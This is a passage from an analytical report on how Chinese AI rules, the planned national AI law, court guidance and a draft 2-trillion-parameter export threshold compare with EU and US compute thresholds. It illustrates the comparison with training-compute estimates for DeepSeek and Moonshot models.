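- human-machine fusion systems (人机融合系统) that strongly affect people's emotions, life or health;
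- algorithm models that can guide social consciousness (社会意识引导能力);
- highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings.

Geopolitechs describes the AI activities in the 2023 list similarly, so the specialised rules seem to have left these categories largely unchanged. Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) gives a fuller version of the first item, which includes effects on people's behaviour.

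None of the three items refers to compute, parameters or users. The second and third loosely describe capabilities, since a system must be able to influence what society thinks or to make decisions with little human involvement, but they set no test or score. All three depend on what the system does to people or where people use it. A small model built to change political opinions would probably be on the list, while a far larger one that designs proteins probably would not, even if it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The ordinary committee would still have to consider the protein model's risk to life and health.

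The item is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A strong language model can write persuasive text on almost any subject, so a strict official could say that it can guide social consciousness. A more lenient official could apply the item only to systems built for that purpose or already reaching a large audience. Under the strict reading, most leading Chinese models would need a second review before release, and perhaps before training.

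Article 26 then exempts many of those models from the second review. A project can skip it if the project falls under filing, registration or approval rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, provided those rules already take ethics into account. Han Kun reads this as covering projects that have already completed filing. The Chinese text refers more generally to activities subject to such supervision, which could exempt a future public chatbot while its developer is still training it.

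On that wider reading, the second review would apply mainly to work that never becomes a public online service, such as medical devices, industrial control systems and models for internal use. A company would need the expert review for a very persuasive model that it kept private, but could rely on the filing if it were preparing to release the model. The ordinary committee would have to review the model in either case.

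Experts normally have 30 days to give their opinion, so the two reviews together take about two months. Follow-up reviews are at most six months apart. The organisation must also enter the project in a national register and report on it every year, which gives the authorities information about some private AI research. A large training run would appear in the register as a listed project only if it fell within one of the three categories.

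The measures rank lower than the CAC's rules on human-like services because the ministries issued them as an ordinary joint document rather than a numbered order. They set no fines of their own and refer to existing laws for penalties. Implementation also seems to be at an early stage, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the industry ministry had begun a trial in provinces with national pilot zones for AI.

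Article 21 lets the industry and science ministries adjust the list as needed, so they could add models above a certain amount of training compute without rewriting the measures. Such an entry could cover laboratories that never offer a model to the public. The Article 26 exemption would still let many public services avoid the second review.

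## The planned national AI law and the Chinese debate on model thresholds

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law. It does not seem to have published a draft by the end of November 2026, so no official text shows whether the law will single out models by compute, size or capability. Officials promised several times in 2026 to speed up the work, while legal scholars still disagree about whether China should have a single AI law yet. The Ministry of Commerce has separately proposed a threshold of 2 trillion parameters for restricting exports.

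### The legislative plans from 2023 to 2026

Every year the State Council publishes a plan of the bills its departments are drafting. It expects to submit some to the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee that year, while others are at an earlier stage.

| Year | AI in the State Council's plan | AI law listed by name |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Draft AI law among the bills in preparation | Yes |
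| 2025 | "Advance legislation for the sound development of AI" | No |
| 2026 | Speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, and improve laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses | No |

Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter of the scholars' draft, denied that the change in 2025 was the retreat it appeared to be, in a newspaper commentary that Geopolitechs (2025) translated. She pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law and a revision of the Company Law had dropped out of some annual plans and still passed, and that the legislature had adopted its laws on family education and noise pollution under different titles from those in the plans. In her view, the looser wording allows the government to prepare a general AI law alongside laws on data, algorithms and particular uses.

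Her examples show that leaving a bill out of a plan does not necessarily end it, but they do not explain why the State Council left this one out. Geopolitechs connects the new wording with the government's strong interest in developing AI, and would be surprised if the legislature adopted anything resembling the EU's AI Act.

The State Council's 2026 plan partly supports Zhang's reading, since it again promises a comprehensive AI law and faster work on it. But the promise appears only in the introduction. The translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 bills for submission that year and 28 more in preparation, including a telecommunications law and a law against cybercrime, but no AI law. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan repeats its 2025 wording almost exactly. It calls on the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation promptly, and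 states that the committee will schedule deliberation "as appropriate".

Officials have since been more definite. In July, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on the "AI Law", using the title the plan had dropped, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). At the same press conference, he presented the trillion-parameter models of DeepSeek and Moonshot as evidence of progress. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised "basic and comprehensive" legislation that would be the main framework for all of China's AI rules.

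Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session at which it ratified the agreement creating a World AI Cooperation Organization. *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (People's Daily, 2026) reports new laws on corruption, public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, and activities in Antarctica.

A national AI law is unlikely before late 2027. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill three times before voting. The Data Security Law took about a year from first reading to adoption, and the Personal Information Protection Law took about ten months. Both were less novel than an AI law would be.

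### Computing power as something to secure

The 2026 plan lists computing power among the "common elements" of AI, along with data, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chain security. In the National Law Review's translation, the government will improve legislation to "protect" these elements. The Chinese verb, 保障, can also mean to guarantee or secure, which makes better sense for computing power because Chinese AI developers are short of it. The plan does not treat a large amount of compute as a sign that a model might be dangerous.

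Legislation on supply could still help regulators. For example, if a law required data centers to record which customers rent large numbers of chips, officials could find out about large training runs without asking the developers. Neither the plan nor Wang's reported remarks mention such a requirement.

The National Data Administration has already published draft opinions on data for AI, which etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) summarises. AI companies would have to prevent banned content, handle emergencies and answer users' complaints. A company that had complied with the law and taken reasonable measures could cite this to reduce its liability. These duties would apply to AI companies in general, including those with small models.

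### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature has already added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support basic research and key technologies, build up training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It imposes no duties on companies and sets no criterion for which models to supervise.

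Article 20 may matter mainly as the legal basis a ministry needs before it can add to companies' duties. The CAC could cite it to require developers to report large training runs, but a general commitment to supervise AI would be a rather weak basis for such a specific duty.

An administrative regulation would be a stronger instrument, since the State Council can use one to create licences and reporting duties. Its 2026 plan includes a revision of one such regulation, the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which the CAC is drafting with the industry and public security ministries. But the Measures govern online services, so they would be an awkward place for rules on models that a laboratory does not release.

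### What the courts do in the meantime

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. The guidance was expressly based on the premise that China had no dedicated AI law, according to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026). The Chinese text, reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026), tells judges to consider the differences between general and specialised models and between open and closed ones, including how far the risks can spread and how much control the developer keeps.

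To decide whether someone was at fault, judges should consider:

- the setting in which people used the AI;
- its degree of autonomy;
- how transparent the technology was;
- the potential risk and the extent of its effects;
- what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the damage.

The list does not include model size, though a judge could consider it under potential risk. Autonomy is the listed factor closest to a capability criterion. A small agent that can move money without approval would count as more autonomous than a far larger model that only drafts letters.

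The court also keeps the ordinary burden of proof unless a statute changes it, so a patient harmed by a very large medical model must currently prove that the provider was at fault. Judges may draw an adverse inference if the company holding key electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason. Under the scholars' draft, the provider of "critical AI" would instead have to prove that it was not at fault.

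The guidance on open-source code is close to a rule that the CASS group proposed in 2024 in version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. Someone who provides a code module free of charge and has disclosed its functions and security risks may escape some liability. The similarity suggests that parts of the expert drafts can take effect before a national law is passed, though it does not prove that the court borrowed from them.

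### One law now, or small laws first?

Chinese jurists have argued more about whether to pass a general AI law soon than about where to set a threshold. That debate also affects thresholds, because a general law is the most natural place to define a category of large models.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the CASS Institute of Law wants to start with small, quick and flexible laws (小快灵立法) on particular problems. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with him and Dai Xin of Peking University, he argues that separate laws can regulate AI more precisely because industries use it so differently. A general law, he says, might contain only vague principles. Court cases, local laws and pilot schemes would meanwhile provide experience for a unified law.

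Zhi says the right time for that law depends on how well legislators understand AI's development, its uses in industry, and the existing rules. He does not specify how to judge whether they understand enough. Because AI changes so quickly, this condition could indefinitely postpone a general law and, with it, a threshold for large models.

His priorities for the next three to five years include the flow of data, algorithms and computing power, and clearer liability for developers, providers and users. He also wants to improve algorithm filing and safety assessments and, in time, move them from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. If legislators copied the current filing rules into a statute, the public-opinion test would carry more legal force, and the duty to file would still depend on a service's influence on the public.

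*AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in 瞭望, a magazine of the state news agency, similarly describes local AI laws as scouting the way for national safety rules. Local laws are a good way to test rules on products such as hospital software. They are less useful for testing a threshold for the largest models, because few cities have a company that trains such models and a developer could move its legal base elsewhere.

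Zhang Linghan agrees that China needs laws on particular elements and sectors, but she thinks a general law remains a priority because separate rules cannot settle AI's legal status, how it should be governed or who is liable when it causes harm. General-purpose models strengthen her case, because no single industry's regulator is responsible for them. If health, finance and education each had their own AI law, all three laws could cover products built on the same model without any of them requiring its developer to test it for dangerous capabilities.

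Dai Xin's proposal lies between these positions. He wants the national law to set up a framework that identifies the values and interests everyone in the AI industry must take seriously, and establishes who decides each question and by what procedure.

Dai's approach would suit a threshold that changes often, though he does not apply it to compute. The legislature could name the regulator, specify the evidence it must consider, and require it to publish a figure and review it every year. The scholars' draft leaves out much of this. It requires unnamed departments to set the grading standards but gives them no deadline.

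Some proposals would grade AI by use. In 2025, Quan Heng, party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other NPC deputies proposed four categories: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and low-risk systems. These closely follow the EU's categories for AI uses. The EU also has a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, to which its compute threshold applies, but the points of the proposal published by Legal Daily do not include one.

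In October 2026 four institutes connected with Zhejiang University published another complete draft. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said it responded to companies' complaints about overlapping compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Caixin introduces the draft with the problems of training on illustrators' work without permission, liability for wrong answers, and how victims of face-swapped videos can gather evidence, all of which can arise with a small model.

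### A threshold of 2 trillion parameters for exports

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of banned and licence-only exports that adds 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministries would restrict exports of the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. "Important data" roughly means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

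Press accounts differ on how the tests combine. The Straits Times presents the data test and the size test together. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc đề xuất hạn chế, cấm xuất khẩu 40 công nghệ* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report, describes two separate rules, a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and possible restrictions on any model with 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The Vietnamese version would cover many more models, because those trained without sensitive data could also be restricted.

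The ministries seem to count all of a model's parameters, since The Straits Times gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example, and K3 reaches 2.8 trillion only if one includes those that are inactive for any given token. This makes the figure a poor substitute for training compute. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. The compute is

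6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 50 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The size test would cover the first model but not the second, even though the second would take ten times as much compute to train. The top-ten test could still cover the second.

The restrictions also leave out the most common ways of selling AI abroad. In 新华网's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that offering a restricted model to foreign users through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting its technology, but installing it on a customer's servers abroad would. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the list, and developers who publish restricted technology as open source could get an automatic licence almost as soon as they apply.

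This last arrangement could matter for safety, even if the ministries did not design it for that purpose. A developer that needs a licence, even an automatic one, has to contact the ministry before publishing, so the government would learn of some very large open models before anyone could download them. The Generative AI Measures do not ensure such advance notice. The ministries could change all of this in the final list. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) gives 15 November as the closing date for comments.

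### Arguments over thresholds in a domestic law

The best argument for a threshold is that it gives regulators early warning about a model. Wang Ruomeng said in November that safety standards and ethical norms should cover AI's whole life cycle, which *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* (Báo Mới, 2026) describes as the period from development to operation. Developers and operators would also have to disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. If such duties are to differ between models during training, regulators need a criterion that developers can check at that stage. A developer then knows the model's compute and parameter count, but the model has no users and the developer may not know what customers will do with it.

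A use-based rule can also apply early. The 2026 ethics measures already require a review before some projects begin, regardless of model size. But their list for expert review names only a few kinds of system, and a general-purpose model with no declared use does not fit it well. A compute threshold would cover such models better than another entry on the list.

Some jurists also argue from foreign practice. Cheng Ying, who helped write the scholars' draft, cites the European and American rules for the most powerful models as examples of concentrating duties on a few developers. Aligning China's threshold with foreign ones would save work for Chinese companies that sell in Europe and already have to count their compute. However, the European and American figures differ by a factor of ten, and the US federal threshold no longer exists, so China would have to decide which foreign rule to follow.

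The export draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters illustrates the objection that numerical thresholds quickly become outdated. Alibaba announced in September 2026 that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If other leading companies follow, the threshold will soon cover ordinary flagship models, and perhaps some that are no longer close to the frontier.

The Ministry of Commerce can deal with this in two ways. It can amend its list without going to the legislature, as it has done several times since 2001, and it can rely on the top-ten test, which needs no updating. Wang also promised periodic reviews of how AI rules work in practice. These are good reasons to keep a figure out of the statute, but they do not rule out one in a lower-ranking text.

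A developer also cannot know before training whether its model will rank among the top ten, because that depends on its rivals. Suppose a model ranks ninth in March and twelfth in August, after three competitors release stronger ones. Lifting the restrictions on it may be sensible for export control, since the technology has become less valuable, but would make little sense for safety, because the model can still do everything it could do in March. That safety is among the rankings suggests that the ministries want to protect valuable technology, since a model that ranks high on safety is presumably less dangerous than others.

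The burden on developers is probably the weakest objection to a high threshold. A rule for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would add no obligations for most small firms, whereas the public-opinion test requires them to file any public chatbot. Jernite and colleagues counted only 15 organisations based in China that had recently published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters. The objection is stronger against a low or unpublished threshold, since small companies would then have to find out whether it applied to them. Wang's proposed transition periods and sector-by-sector sandboxes, where companies can experiment under supervision, would ease the burden on those near the threshold.

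Zhi's argument that AI needs different rules in different industries is harder to answer, and the government seems to agree with it. According to 联合早报's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* (2026), a State Council meeting in October called for graded and categorised measures suited to each industry. A compute threshold would not address harm that depends on the setting, such as a wrong diagnosis. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks and weapons, because a model that can help with them is dangerous in any industry.

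The Commerce Ministry made a capability argument of this kind in October. The draft bans exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. The spokesperson justified the controls by saying that non-state actors or malicious organisations could use such technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and said that the aim was to keep AI under human control.

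The same reasoning would support safety duties for developers in China, since someone who misuses such a model could also be in China. That reasoning is easy to apply to a tool built to write malware, but harder to apply to a general model that has become good at finding software flaws through ordinary training in programming. A regulator would still need to decide which developers of general models must run a cyber test, and could use compute to help choose them.

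## One model under every rule, and what the differences show

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In China the figure has no legal effect. DeepSeek has to file a public chatbot that runs on V3, just as a phone maker has to file one that runs on a far smaller model.

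### DeepSeek-V3's training compute

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. Only the active parameters count, so the usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware figures roughly agree. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and at the usual 20% to 60% of that speed, the run would total between 1.9 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so the same hours could also have produced a larger total, and the parameter and token counts are the better guide.

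The EU's broader definition of training compute adds little to V3's total. DeepSeek reports 119,000 chip-hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which together would raise the total by about 5%, to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also trained V3 on answers from its R1 reasoning models, and the European Commission would expect it to count the compute used to generate those answers. That compute, plus any later work on V3, would have to be about twice that of the original run to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP.

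### The duties that V3 triggers

In Europe, V3 is far above the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose but below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, so DeepSeek does not have to notify anyone. The Commission could still designate V3 as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission can designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and points to the specialised data that ESM3 takes in and produces.

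V3 took three times as much compute as ESM3, and DeepSeek claimed when it released V3 that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would have been a fairly good argument for designation at the end of 2024. The argument is weaker now, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones and the leading models have since improved a lot.

California's and New York's laws do not cover V3. New York's threshold is $100 million, and DeepSeek estimates that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour each and excluding earlier research and experiments. New York's provision on distilled models probably makes no difference, because the R1 models would presumably themselves have been too small and cheap to qualify.

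The American rule that applies to V3 is the Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology. V3 falls in its lower tier, between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so an American fund that wanted to buy a stake in DeepSeek would probably have to notify the Treasury. The compute figure therefore matters more to an American investor than to DeepSeek's Chinese regulator.

China's requirements for V3 vary with how it is used, although the model and its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute stay the same. If DeepSeek opens a chatbot to the public, it has to file the service. A company whose public assistant runs on that filed service only has to register, and a bank that downloads V3 for its own staff has to do neither.

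A companion app would need a further security assessment on reaching 100,000 monthly users, whether it was built on V3 or a tiny model. V3 has far fewer parameters than the 2 trillion in the October 2026 draft of the export list.

The two Chinese texts that name compute don't specify enough to classify V3. From TC260's first framework alone, an official could not tell whether the model reaches the "certain threshold" for registration. Under the scholars' draft, the official would have to guess the thresholds for compute, parameters and use, and then decide whether the exemption for free and open-source AI excludes V3 from the law altogether. The CASS group's Model AI Law is easier to apply because version 1.0 gives every foundation model developer extra duties, regardless of model size. Whether V3 would also need a permit depends on a negative list that nobody has written.

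### Larger Chinese models

DeepSeek's next flagship is almost exactly at the European threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on two models from April 2026, gives the figures the formula needs, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives them for a model by DeepSeek's rival Moonshot.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
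| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 3% short of 10^25, but it covers only pre-training. If the later stages added 5%, as they did for V3, the total would pass the threshold. They probably added more, since DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then combined the experts into one by distillation. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, which could put the total on either side of the threshold.

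If V4's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would take on the EU's systemic-risk duties and lose the documentation exemption that V4's open-source licence otherwise gives it. American investors would face a Treasury ban instead of a notification requirement. DeepSeek's (2026) technical documentation calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model", the EU's term, and gives the number of parameters but not the training compute.

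In China, V4-Pro has the same filing duty and pass rate as V3, although it took almost three times as much compute. It is below the proposed export threshold of 2 trillion parameters, but could still be covered if it ranked among the world's top ten models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is over that threshold. Kimi (2026), the website for Moonshot's models, announced it in July and left the details of its training to a later report. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active parameters at 104 billion. The formula needs a token count as well, but one can work backwards from the threshold:

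10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^13 tokens.

K3 would thus pass 10^25 FLOP with 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than K2 had and about half of V4-Pro's 33 trillion. With 33 trillion, it would reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. So K3 very probably exceeds the European threshold and very probably falls short of California's, which would take 160 trillion tokens to reach.

Total parameters also track compute poorly across the four models in the table. Kimi K2 has about 50% more parameters than V3 but took slightly less compute to train. V4-Flash took a quarter less compute than V3, yet DeepSeek reports that the V4-Flash base model beat the base model of the later V3.2 on most of the company's internal tests.

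### How many Chinese models exceed 10^25 FLOP

The research organisation Epoch AI has identified 33 published models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Four are Chinese:

- GLM-4-Plus, from Zhipu, at 3.6 × 10^25;
- Doubao-pro, from ByteDance, at 2.5 × 10^25;
- GLM-4 (0116), also from Zhipu, at 1.2 × 10^25;
- Pangu Ultra, from Huawei, at 1.1 × 10^25.

None of the four is near 10^26. Only two models on the list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, have estimates above that.

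Epoch calculated three of the Chinese figures from parameters and training data. It inferred the figure for GLM-4-Plus from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute Epoch knew. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold. A Chinese regulator without reports from developers would have the same difficulty estimating compute.

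Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. These include the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. K3 probably brings the Chinese total to five, and V4-Pro may bring it to six. The true number is likely to be higher, because the list ends in mid-2025 and other large Chinese models have come out since.

### The texts side by side

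| Text | Trigger | Number fixed? | Who decides | Stage | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute, or the Commission's view of capability and impact | Yes, 10^25 FLOP | Provider, by its own count; Commission can exempt or designate | From planning of the run | Notify, test, reduce risks, secure the model |
| US Treasury investment rule | Training compute of a Chinese developer | Yes, 10^23 and 10^25 for general models | American investor | Before the investment | Notify, or do not invest |
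| California SB 53 | Training compute; revenue for heavier duties | Yes, 10^26 operations and $500 million | Developer | From training onwards | Safety and transparency duties |
| Algorithm rules, 2022 | Influence on public opinion or action | No | Company; officials can order an assessment | Around launch | Assess and file |
| Generative AI Measures, 2023 | Same | No | Company; officials review the filing | Before launch, in practice | Assess and file |
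| TC260 framework 1.0, 2024 | Computing and reasoning capacities, or industry | No | Unspecified | Unspecified | Register (proposal) |
| TC260 framework 2.0, 2025 | Scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application | No | Each sector's regulator | Mainly in use | Controls that match the risk level (guidance) |
| Model AI Law 1.0, 2023 | Place on the negative list | No | A new AI office | Before development | Permit (draft) |
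| Scholars' draft, 2024 | Infrastructure, effect on people, or compute, parameters and use | No | Officials, who notify the provider | Mostly after launch | Register, assess yearly, keep an emergency plan (draft) |
| AI ethics measures, 2026 | Possible ethical risk; listed activities for expert review | No | Project leader, then a committee | Before the project | Ethics review |
| Human-like services, 2026 | Emotional interaction; number of users | Yes, 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | Provider; CAC can order an assessment | At launch and at the user threshold | Security assessment |
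| Draft export list, 2026 | Total parameters and training data, or world ranking | Yes, 2 trillion parameters | Commerce and science ministries | Before export | Licence (draft) |

The EU considers user numbers as well as compute when it decides whether to designate a model, so the table does not support a simple contrast between compute-based rules in the West and user-based rules in China. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the designation criteria in Annex XIII relates to compute. It also argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. On that reading, a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP has met only part of the test.

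European law is not always clearer. *Beyond Training* cites Carey's criticism that the Act makes the law uncertain by relying on "systemic risk" and leaves much of the task of defining the risks to private companies. A European developer can count compute to find out whether the duties apply, but it can still be hard to tell what they require.

Some accounts instead overstate China's use of compute criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists a draft Chinese AI law, alongside the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110, among the texts that have explicitly adopted regulation by compute. If this means the scholars' draft, the claim is only partly right, because the drafters named compute but gave no figure.

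Chinese regulators have put user figures into a binding rule and a parameter count into a draft export list. The remaining difference is that no binding Chinese safety duty depends on a model's size or capability, and no Chinese rule requires a developer to report a training run because of its size.

The treatment of V3 cannot explain this difference. A regulator would have left its training run alone whether it was concerned mainly with online speech, wanted to help the industry, or thought that harm arises when people use a model. Cases in which these motives would lead to different rules are more informative.

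### Control of online content

Sheehan and Singer say China has written its binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), likewise says China regulated AI so early mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse.

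One of her examples is Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores in April 2018 because of inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which recommended stories by popularity and users' tastes without checking whether they were true. The authorities made the company add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values. The rules that extended the public-opinion test beyond news took effect seven months later.

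The CAC's reuse of a phrase from its news rules strongly supports this explanation, as do the filing tests, in which more than half of the 31 risks are political or concern discrimination. A training run has no audience, so an official with these concerns has little reason to count the computing operations it uses.

Content control explains the 2026 rules less well. The measures on human-like services use a user count, but mainly to protect users from emotional dependence, and the ethics measures apply to research that may never be seen outside a laboratory. Content control also does not explain why China has no separate test for dangerous capabilities. The EU has both user thresholds for large platforms and a compute threshold for models, and the two do not conflict.

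### Priority for industrial development

Angela Zhang is also the main proponent of the view that Chinese AI law exists largely to encourage the industry. She argues that the Generative AI Measures and the local AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and investors that the government wants growth. In her account, the state has little incentive to regulate AI companies strictly because it not only makes policy but also invests in them, supplies them with data and buys from them. American limits on chip exports and China's weak economy since 2023 have reduced that incentive further. Sheehan and Singer agree that Chinese officials currently give more weight to development than to risk, in both what they say and what they do.

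The best evidence is how far the CAC softened the Generative AI Measures between April and July 2023. Officials also see computing power as something to supply and take pride in large models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* highlights K3's size, which suggests that officials don't regard 2.8 trillion parameters as a warning sign.

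The wish to help the industry explains the light duties better than it explains the choice of trigger. A threshold at 10^26 FLOP would probably affect no Chinese company today, or at most a few of the richest, so officials who cared only about helping the industry would have preferred it to the public-opinion test.

Concern about content and concern for industry together fit the record better than either does alone, and Angela Zhang's account combines them. The rules are strict for models offered to the public and lenient almost everywhere else. Zhang warns that this leniency could leave regulation lagging behind the technology until an accident happens. A duty to report large training runs might reduce that risk at low cost to most companies.

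The export draft is harder to reconcile with a wish to help AI companies. Developers would need a licence to transfer a very large model's core technology abroad, which would restrict their business somewhat even if the state gained. Officials seem to want the industry to grow while staying under Chinese control.

### Risk that arises in use

Many Chinese jurists believe that AI's dangers come mainly from how people use it. This view underlies Zhi Zhenfeng's case for separate laws, TC260's advice to sector regulators and the exclusion of research from the Generative AI Measures.

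This is correct for much of what the CAC regulates, and even Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, accept it for most AI duties. For example, V3 can sort a bank's internal documents without influencing anyone else.

Other Chinese texts take a different view. The Model AI Law would require permits before development, and the ethics measures call for a review before a project begins. The Commerce Ministry's proposed limits on exporting hacking technology depend on what malicious users could do with the technology. Sheehan and Singer see TC260's second framework as an attempt to think ahead about weapons and loss of control.

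Open models are the hardest case for a rule based on use. Anyone can download V3, so if such a model could help someone break into a power company's network, filings by the Chinese firms that run chatbots on it would not prevent that.

### Criteria that officials can fill in later

Chinese drafters often put a criterion in a law and leave a lower-ranking body to set the figure. Cheng Ying and Zheng Zhifeng, who worked on the scholars' draft, defend this practice for AI. It also suits a system that relies on technical standards. Sheehan and Singer describe these standards as "highly iterative, light-touch" instruments that regulators develop with the leading companies. The clearest precedent is the rule on data protection officers, which had no figure until the CAC set one.

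This is the best explanation for the missing numbers in the two 2024 texts. The TC260 document gives no reason for the blank, so the explanation there is inferred from the drafting habit.

It explains much less about the binding rules, which do not mention training compute and so leave no compute threshold for officials to fill in. The open-ended grading clauses in the 2022 algorithm rules and the Generative AI Measures would let regulators add a criterion, but they do not call for a compute figure.

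Chinese officials do use numerical criteria. The text that sets user thresholds for human-like services has the same rank as the Generative AI Measures, and the filing tests have fixed pass rates. A company can measure all of these from its own records, so officials seem willing to set numbers when they know what they want to count. Their preference for open criteria may therefore partly reflect that they have not yet decided whether model size matters.

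Nor does leaving room for change require a blank, since European legislators started with a provisional figure that the Commission can amend.

### Few domestic models near the foreign thresholds

A threshold that hardly any Chinese model reached may have been of little use to China. The earliest of the four Chinese models on Epoch's list, Zhipu's GLM-4 (0116), came out in January 2024, five months after the Generative AI Measures took effect.

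Epoch's other data suggest the same, although Epoch does not use them to explain Chinese law. The compute of the ten largest Chinese models grew by a factor of 2.9 a year from late 2021 to January 2025, compared with 4.8 for models from elsewhere. Many Chinese companies are short of compute, and Epoch reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in one year as Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

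A shortage of very large models would explain why Chinese regulators did not copy the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but they could still have chosen a lower one. V3's training compute is more than thirty times the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, and the US Treasury chose the same figure for its lower tier with Chinese developers in mind.

Chinese models are also closer to the frontier in ability than in compute. Epoch AI found that they have trailed the leading American models by seven months on average since 2023. DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Even if that estimate is 2.2 times too high, V3 took about a fifth as much compute. A Chinese regulator who adopted the European threshold in 2024 would have missed one of the country's strongest models. This is a good argument for using a lower threshold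 or a capability test, rather than having neither.

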